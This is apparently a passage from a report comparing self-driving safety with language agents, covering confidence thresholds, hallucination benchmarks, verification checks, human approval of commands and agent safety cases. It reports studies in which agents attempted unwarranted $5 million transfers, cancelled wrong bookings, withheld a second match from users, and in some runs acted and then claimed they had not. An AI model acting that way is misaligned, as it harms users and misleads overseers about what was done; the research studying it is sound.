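$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

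A model should answer only if its confidence is above 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. The models were told the penalty but almost never declined to answer, however large it was. On a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and only 26% of its decisions matched the rule. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Applying the rule in separate software, using the confidence each model had stated, improved every model's score.

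In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a much closer link. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they asked 16 separate questions, some about probability and some requiring a decision. They then checked whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they call the latent belief, could account for all the responses. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

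$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each question, and $\beta$ is positive. The model is as likely as not to act when the right-hand side is zero. If $\alpha$ is 2.2 and $\beta$ is 2, that happens at a $z$ of 25%, which is the model's actual action threshold for that question.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some responses predicted the others well, and the probability a model stated when asked had over 90% of that predictive power. GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to the thresholds it was told to use, whether the instructions gave a probability, the penalties for two errors or the odds of a bet. Weaker models responded differently depending on the wording. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), an earlier study with a related method, also found only a small gap between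 the strongest models' stated beliefs and their decisions.

Smolin and Wilder's results probably differ from the exam study's for more than one reason. The studies used different models and gave them different choices. Smolin and Wilder's models chose between two ordinary actions, at thresholds from 5% to 33%. The exam required models to withhold an answer, often at thresholds above 90%, and training may have made them reluctant to do that. So a model's stated probability may predict well whether it will order a test but poorly whether it will admit that it doesn't know.

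Smolin and Wilder had the same model reason about the same case several times, and found that about half the variation in its stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning it happened to follow. An estimate from one run is therefore an imperfect guide to what the model will do in another.

### Guessing on a quiz and guessing in action

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. It asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software, and allows models to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the autumn of 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% in November,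 both at maximum effort.

A model can have a rate of 50% without getting half the questions wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Together, the rate and the net score imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered roughly 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer correctly, about 59%, but only 5% wrongly, so its net score was higher (54 against 48).

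Neither figure measures how often an agent acts on false beliefs. The quiz tests what a model remembers, while Gupta's agent was wrong about a folder it had tried to create moments earlier. An agent can also check its guesses, and if it gets a file's name wrong and sees an error message, it has lost only about a second. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly notes that in programming, an attempt that may fail can still be useful. But a wrong command, unlike a wrong quiz answer, can affect everything the agent does afterwards. A model with a low quiz rate could still overwrite files if it seldom checks its work.

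The best-known explanation for why language models guess is that developers reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) makes this argument in two steps. It first considers facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. It shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to imitate the text should be expected to get at least about a fifth of such birthdays wrong. It then considers how models are tested after this training. Most of the influential tests it examined gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.05 points on average, while saying "I don't know" is worth nothing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

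"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that popular tests state a confidence target $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 90%. Wang and colleagues used the same rule, expressed in terms of the penalty instead of the confidence target. Their results suggest that stating the penalty in the question does little for a model that hasn't been trained to respond to it. This doesn't refute the proposal, which is meant to change what developers train for.

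Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, objected that users might abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, so developers would have a commercial reason to reward guessing even if the tests did not. The spread from 4% to 59% on the Artificial Analysis quiz also shows that developers facing much the same public tests can produce very different models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the hallucinated actions in their tests came from training for conversation, which encourages a model to fill gaps with something plausible. That habit suits a chat better than work on an office network. This explanation is compatible with the one about exam grading. But better grading alone might not have saved Gupta's files, because the agent needed to look in the folder, and no one had asked it a question it could decline to answer.

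### Giving the agent a belief to consult

One way to help an agent look in the right place is to have a separate program track its uncertainty. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this in three text-based games. In one, the agent has to find household objects hidden in cupboards, drawers and appliances. The program kept a probability for each place an object could be, and the agent could query it to find out where the object might be. When the agent searched a place and found nothing, the program set that probability to zero and scaled up the rest.

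Suppose an egg may be in any of five places, with probabilities of 50%, 21%, 13%, 9% and 7%. If the first place is empty, the probability that the egg is in the second rises from 21% to 42%. Searching in order of likelihood takes about 2 searches on average, compared with 3 in random order.

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Combining beliefs with a check for invalid actions helped in every setting, though only slightly where Sonnet already solved nearly everything. Beliefs also helped more than only a memory of what the agent had seen. When the researchers made some hiding places more likely than others, agents that received the probabilities finished sooner than agents that received only the list of possible places, though both groups did about equally well by the end.

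In one game, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the bin. The egg was already in the bin. Without the belief program, Sonnet used up all its moves searching the fridge, shelves, drawers and stove. With the program, Sonnet learned that the bin was a possible place, tried more sensible places first and then found the egg in the bin.

That example also shows why the result is hard to generalise. The researchers wrote the program by hand and built in the game's rules about where an egg can start, which neither the agent on its own nor the plain memory had. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from those rules rather than from tracking uncertainty. The program's beliefs were also accurate by design. If it had wrongly ruled out the bin, an agent that trusted it would have searched everywhere else.

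## Which lessons carry over to language agents

Two engineers have disagreed in print about how much experience with driving systems applies to language models. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that the two are similar because both make statistical guesses, one about the next word and the other about the next steering input. She compares a car braking for a shadow with a search box completing a familiar phrase, and expects language models to perform poorly, as cars have, when conditions differ from their training data.

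Steven Shladover, who has worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, rejects the comparison. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he sees "fundamental differences" between arranging words and driving on public roads, where mistakes can kill bystanders. By his figures, US drivers have an injury crash about once every 61,000 hours of driving, and he considers it extremely difficult to build complex software that runs that long without failing.

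Cummings wrote in 2023 and Shladover in 2024, when people mostly used language models to produce text. Cummings said that a language model may give you nonsense, while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast is weaker now that agents can delete records and send money. A particular lesson from vehicles carries over if agents meet the condition that makes it work there, even if the two systems differ in other ways.

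### Setting the threshold by the cost of error

A car's planner chooses among a few kinds of action, and engineers can estimate in advance how much harm each may do. An agent's tools may do anything from reading a file to sending money, and the harm from a single command depends on its target. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago with 72% confidence. The address may be reliable enough for sending printed documents but not something valuable.

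Suppose an agent is 97% sure that a database is a test copy and has to decide whether to delete it. Leaving a test copy in place counts as a loss of 1, because someone has to delete it later, and deleting a live database counts as a loss of 1,000. By the threshold formula, the agent should leave the database alone if the chance that it is live exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so it would have to be about 99.9% sure that the database is a test copy before deleting it. At 97%, deleting has an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, while leaving the database alone has an expected loss of 0.97.

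Now suppose the agent can look for recent customer orders in the database, at a cost of 0.01. If this check always gave the right answer, the agent would delete only test copies, and the expected cost would fall to 0.01. If the check is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, a result of "test copy" lowers the chance that the database is live from 3% to

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.01}{0.03 \times 0.01 + 0.97 \times 0.99} \approx 0.03\%$$

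That is below the threshold, so the agent can delete the database. The table gives the expected cost of each choice with the imperfect check.

| Harm of deleting a live database | Delete at once | Leave it alone | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (there is a recent backup) | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the threshold is 0.01%, so the agent should leave the database alone even after a reassuring result, which makes the check useless. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, as the potential harm grows, the best choice can change from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without a check. Deletion would become reasonable again if a second check that fails independently of the first also gave a reassuring result, because the chance that the database is live would then fall to about 0.0003%.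 A second check that read the same outdated settings file as the first would not justify deletion.

The example also depends on the 97% being accurate. Suppose the agent is 97% sure about each of a set of databases, but 20% of them are live. If deleting a live one does 1,000 units of harm, following the imperfect check now has an expected harm of about 2 units, compared with 0.8 for leaving every database alone. A quick check is therefore not always enough to protect against an overconfident agent.

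An action may also depend on several beliefs at once, as *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) points out about voice assistants. An assistant may be 95% sure that someone was talking to it, 95% sure who it was and 95% sure what they said. If these beliefs are independent, it can be only about 86% sure that all three are true, which is too low for an action where a mistake would be serious.

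Existing agents do not reliably become more careful when more is at stake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account did not contain enough money.

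The agents often failed even though they had the information they needed to stop. When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned that information. Similarly, the Waymo car detected deep water and drove in. The models were released before the autumn of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues use separate software to calculate what is at stake in each action that would change something, and then to approve, check or block the action. When they varied only the potential harm, the software ran checks in none of the low-harm cases, 16% of the medium-harm cases and 63% of the high-harm cases. It let through no harmful actions in the high-harm cases, while a version that left out the stakes let them through 64% of the time.

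The software did less well in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It cut harmful actions from 19% to 8% of cases, but the agent completed fewer tasks (28%, down from 35.5%). Someone also has to tell the software how harmful each outcome would be, which is harder for an agent with many tools than for a car.

### Asking a person to confirm

The usual safeguard for a risky action is to ask the user first. The Tempe crash showed how poorly people monitor a system that rarely fails, and approving an agent's commands is a similar job. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

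Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

In the database example, a confirmation request that stopped 13.6% of mistaken deletions would lower the expected loss from deleting only from 30 to 26. Users might catch more mistakes with their own data, since the testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default.

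Combining the two safeguards would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If the check's mistakes and the testers' mistakes had been independent, the testers would probably have caught about 16, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

People may be better at reviewing a whole plan than individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They might reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how many mistakes they catch. Still, people probably give more attention to one question about an important decision than to the fiftieth request to run a command.

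### Checking against an independent source

A second sensor is useful in a car if it fails for different reasons than the first. Asking the same language model again usually doesn't provide this independence, because the model has the same training and is often reading the same text. Reading a file back or running a test is a better check, because the result depends on the state of the computer. Claude Code's automated check similarly looks for unsaved work in a project before allowing a command that could discard it.

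An agent's own doubts are a poor guide to what it should check. Song and Cai (2026) point out in *Ask the World Before Acting* that an agent that checks only the beliefs it is unsure of will never find the false beliefs it is confident about. If it has ten false beliefs and is confident about six, it can find at most four.

Researchers compared ways for a language agent to check its beliefs in simulated worlds that changed while it worked. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In tasks about places and objects, checking the least certain beliefs left 30.3% of the agent's beliefs correct at the end, compared with 30.7% for checking at fixed intervals. In tasks that required using tools in the right order, checking at fixed intervals left 31.3% correct, while choosing checks by how much the task depended on each belief left 49.1% correct.

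Each check took a step that the agent could have used for the task. In one comparison, ignoring the agent's stated uncertainty when choosing checks raised the share of correct beliefs from 43% to 49% but cut the task success rate from 20.5% to 8.2%. Cars face this trade-off less often, because they can usually keep driving while their sensors take another reading.

A tool can also return an incomplete answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to cancel a reservation for someone whose name matched two bookings. When the search listed both, 36 older agents cancelled one anyway in 20% of runs. When it showed one booking but reported two matches, they cancelled one in 54%. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second booking and cancelled neither. But when the search returned only the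 first booking with no sign of another, even these models cancelled it in over 90% of runs.

The agent cannot fully solve this by being more careful. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one match or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. Repeating the search doesn't help, for the same reason that a second laser sweep doesn't expose a reflection.

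They then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop and compared four ways of looking up an account. The simulated users knew their own street addresses.

| What the lookup does | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match, which is the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
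| Returns both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with street addresses partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the user gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one matching customer, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check avoided the errors with almost no drop in completion. The table leaves out a drawback of partly hiding the addresses, which is that the agent read out the other customer's street name when it asked which account to use. This happened in nearly two thirds of the conversations where it could. These figures come from 13 older agents, but two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations when the lookup returned the other customer first.

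Users' statements are also evidence, but agents used them inconsistently. Older agents usually stopped when a user said a folder was empty but the record showed one item in it. But they became more likely to act when a user said there was only one matching reservation and the search returned two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should look the fact up if a harmless search can settle it, and otherwise ask the user.

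### Keeping the history of a belief

Uber's software lost the history that would have shown a woman's path across the road. Language agents seem less likely to lose such history, since they can keep a full transcript of their work. But many also save short notes for later sessions, and a note can leave out the circumstances that made it true.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to delete a to-do file. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies that it should just handle the task and not ask. The agent then saves a note that the user "Prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts". The user was talking about one unimportant file, but the note isn't limited to that file. *The Memory Trap* then tests what agents with such notes do on other tasks. In one, the agent is asked to cancel an appointment that seems to be a duplicate, and it can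 compare the two bookings first.

A better record would include where each belief came from. Wang and colleagues store when the agent wrote each memory, who or what supplied it, the observation it was based on and the recorded confidence. They also train a separate model to use such information to estimate the probability that a memory is wrong. This reduced the average gap between stated and actual accuracy from about 32 percentage points to 8.

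An agent can also lose track of its uncertainty when it imagines what will happen next. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to change lanes but can't see into the blind spot. If there is a 5% chance that another car is there, ten imagined lane changes will all go safely 60% of the time, and the driver may then change lanes without looking. A direct record that the blind spot is unknown would prompt the driver to look. A language agent can make the same mistake when it imagines running a command on a database it has not inspected.

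### Stopping safely

For a car, stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. Cummings describes a Cruise taxi that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn. The Prius hit it. Most language agents can pause more safely, because files and databases usually stay the same while the agent waits for an answer.

Pausing halfway can still do harm when the steps depend on each other. In tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller with no flight. An agent can avoid this by checking that a replacement is available before it cancels anything, and by saving the step it can't undo for last.

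An agent also has to report accurately whether it has stopped. In about 18% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent took no harmful action but did not say that it was refusing or needed more information. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it had not. The false claim is worse because a user who believes it has no reason to repair the damage.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone learns in time that it needs undoing. When Zhao and colleagues made cancellations reversible, agents that had previously held back cancelled more often. Of the 12 agents that acted despite the second match, 11 told the user about that match in at most half of those runs.

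### Counting interventions

Users differ in how readily they interrupt an agent, just as test drivers differ in how readily they take over. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude Code does between a user's message and its next stop. Experienced users also approved every action automatically in a larger share of sessions, over 40% compared with about 20% for new users.

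New users usually approve actions one at a time, so they can stop a bad command by rejecting it. Experienced users let the agent run and interrupt it later, so their higher interruption rate isn't evidence that the agent got worse as people used it. Because the rate depends on how users approve actions, a company could double or halve it by changing how its product asks for approval.

Users also interrupt for different reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, which may mean the agent held a false belief. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user had got enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and Anthropic could not check the sorting because its privacy rules prevented it from reading the conversations.

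Language agents can also be measured by how often they stop to ask the user a question, which has no close equivalent in the disengagement reports. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. But 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The study can't show whether it asked at the right moments, or how often it should have asked and didn't.

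Like disengagement counts, both counts miss errors that nobody notices. Examining one risky kind of action, such as commands that delete data, would be more useful. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Checking how many of those were based on a false belief would reveal more about safety than the interruption rate for all the other actions.

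### Arguing that an agent is safe for a stated use

A safety case for a car depends on its operating domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how engineers define these domains with ontologies, structured descriptions of the objects, conditions and rules a vehicle may encounter.

Several frameworks for agents borrow a different idea from driving, the numbered levels of automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports one such adaptation by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) matches programming agents to the driving levels one by one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its five levels by the user's role. These levels describe how independently an agent works, but a safety case also needs to specify which records the agent may change and under what conditions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026)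 comes closer to this, because at its highest level people set and authorise the agent's boundaries before it starts.

Some of those boundaries are easier to enforce for an agent than for a car. A car has to detect for itself when fog is too thick to drive in, but a company can give an agent an account without permission to delete anything.

The safety cases proposed for AI models in 2024 have the same structure as those for cars. Suppose a shop wants an agent to update customers' delivery addresses, and accepts one change to the wrong account per 10,000 requests. The agent's safety case might contain these claims.

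| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change only addresses | The permissions on its account | Someone gives it wider permissions |
| The lookup reveals when two customers match | Tests with added duplicates | The lookup returns only the first match |
| The agent asks for more details when two customers match | Thousands of simulated requests | The shop switches to a new model |
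| The shop can reverse a wrong change before a parcel leaves | Saved old addresses and an email to the account holder | The account holder does not read the email |

A good score on a standard benchmark might not support the second and third claims. The shop that Zhao and colleagues modified comes from tau-bench, a widely used benchmark. In the original, no two customers share a name and postcode, so an agent could pass every test without facing the problem.

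Counting successful requests would not be enough either. By the rule of three, 30,000 requests without an error would support the target of one in 10,000. But if only one request in 1,000 comes from a customer who shares a name and postcode with someone else, those 30,000 requests include only about 30 such cases. Thirty cases without an error show only that the agent's error rate in such cases is probably below 10%.

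Agents are easier to test than cars. The shop can simulate 3,000 requests from customers with matching details, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the lookup. If the agent makes no errors, its error rate in such cases is probably below 0.1%. But the simulated customers have to resemble real ones, many of whom will have moved house and given the shop a street address that no longer matches its records.

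### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can usually agree on a list of things a car should have detected, so they can count the pedestrians it missed. It is hard to count the facts a language agent misses in ordinary use, because nobody has such a list for agents. A shared folder may contain thousands of facts, and which ones the agent should have noticed depends on the task.

Experiments can get around this by changing one fact at a time. Liu and colleagues use paired tasks and Zhao and colleagues add a second customer, much as researchers delete cars or insert phantoms in driving simulations. Neither kind of experiment can show how often each problem occurs.

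Language agents also have a much wider range of possible actions than driving policies. The policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) chooses from 91 combinations of seven accelerations and 13 steering angles. Liu and colleagues' test environments contain 176 tools that can change something, and many of them accept any text as input. Nobody can assign a penalty to every possible command in advance. It is more practical to divide actions roughly into those that can be undone and those that can't, although this puts a badly worded email in the same category as a lost database.

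Investigators also can't always establish what was true. They can check whether a folder existed, but the user may not have decided whether "clean up the old files" included the backups. The agent's belief about what the user wanted may then be neither true nor false, and only asking the user can settle it.

The most serious difference may be that an agent can treat its own earlier text as evidence. When it reads its own note that the tests passed, the note looks much like a report from someone else. A car's tracker also builds on its earlier estimates, but new sensor readings correct them many times a second. An agent may rely on a note for months without checking it against what it describes. Recording the source of each note would help, as long as the agent gives less weight to its own conclusions than to test results.

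Agents have some advantages that partly offset these problems. They can often check a fact in a second, wait without blocking traffic, and describe their doubts in words. *open questions in physical ai safety* argues that safety tools for software cannot simply be transferred to robots. Software developers can count on trying things out in advance, but a robot's simulation of the physical world gives only an estimate. For example, a programming agent can first run a risky command on a copy of the files, but a car can't rehearse overtaking this way.

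The lack of an explicit object list also sets language agents apart from autonomous vehicles less than it used to. Some newer driving models are single networks trained end to end, from camera images to steering. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes a model trained on images and text that produces driving actions directly, and adds training to tie the model's reasoning to the actual objects in the scene. Even systems with a separate perception stage may output less information about objects than the conventional design does. The perception software in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the driving policy has to infer the difference from size and speed.

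In one simulated drive in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, was driving and came up behind a vehicle blocking its way. It crept forward, swerved left, then crept forward again, and the drive ended with a collision and a timeout after 72.9% of the route. The model had misjudged how the other vehicle was moving, which side to pass on and where it could drive. Each new attempt relied on the same false beliefs because the model had not used the previous failure to correct them.
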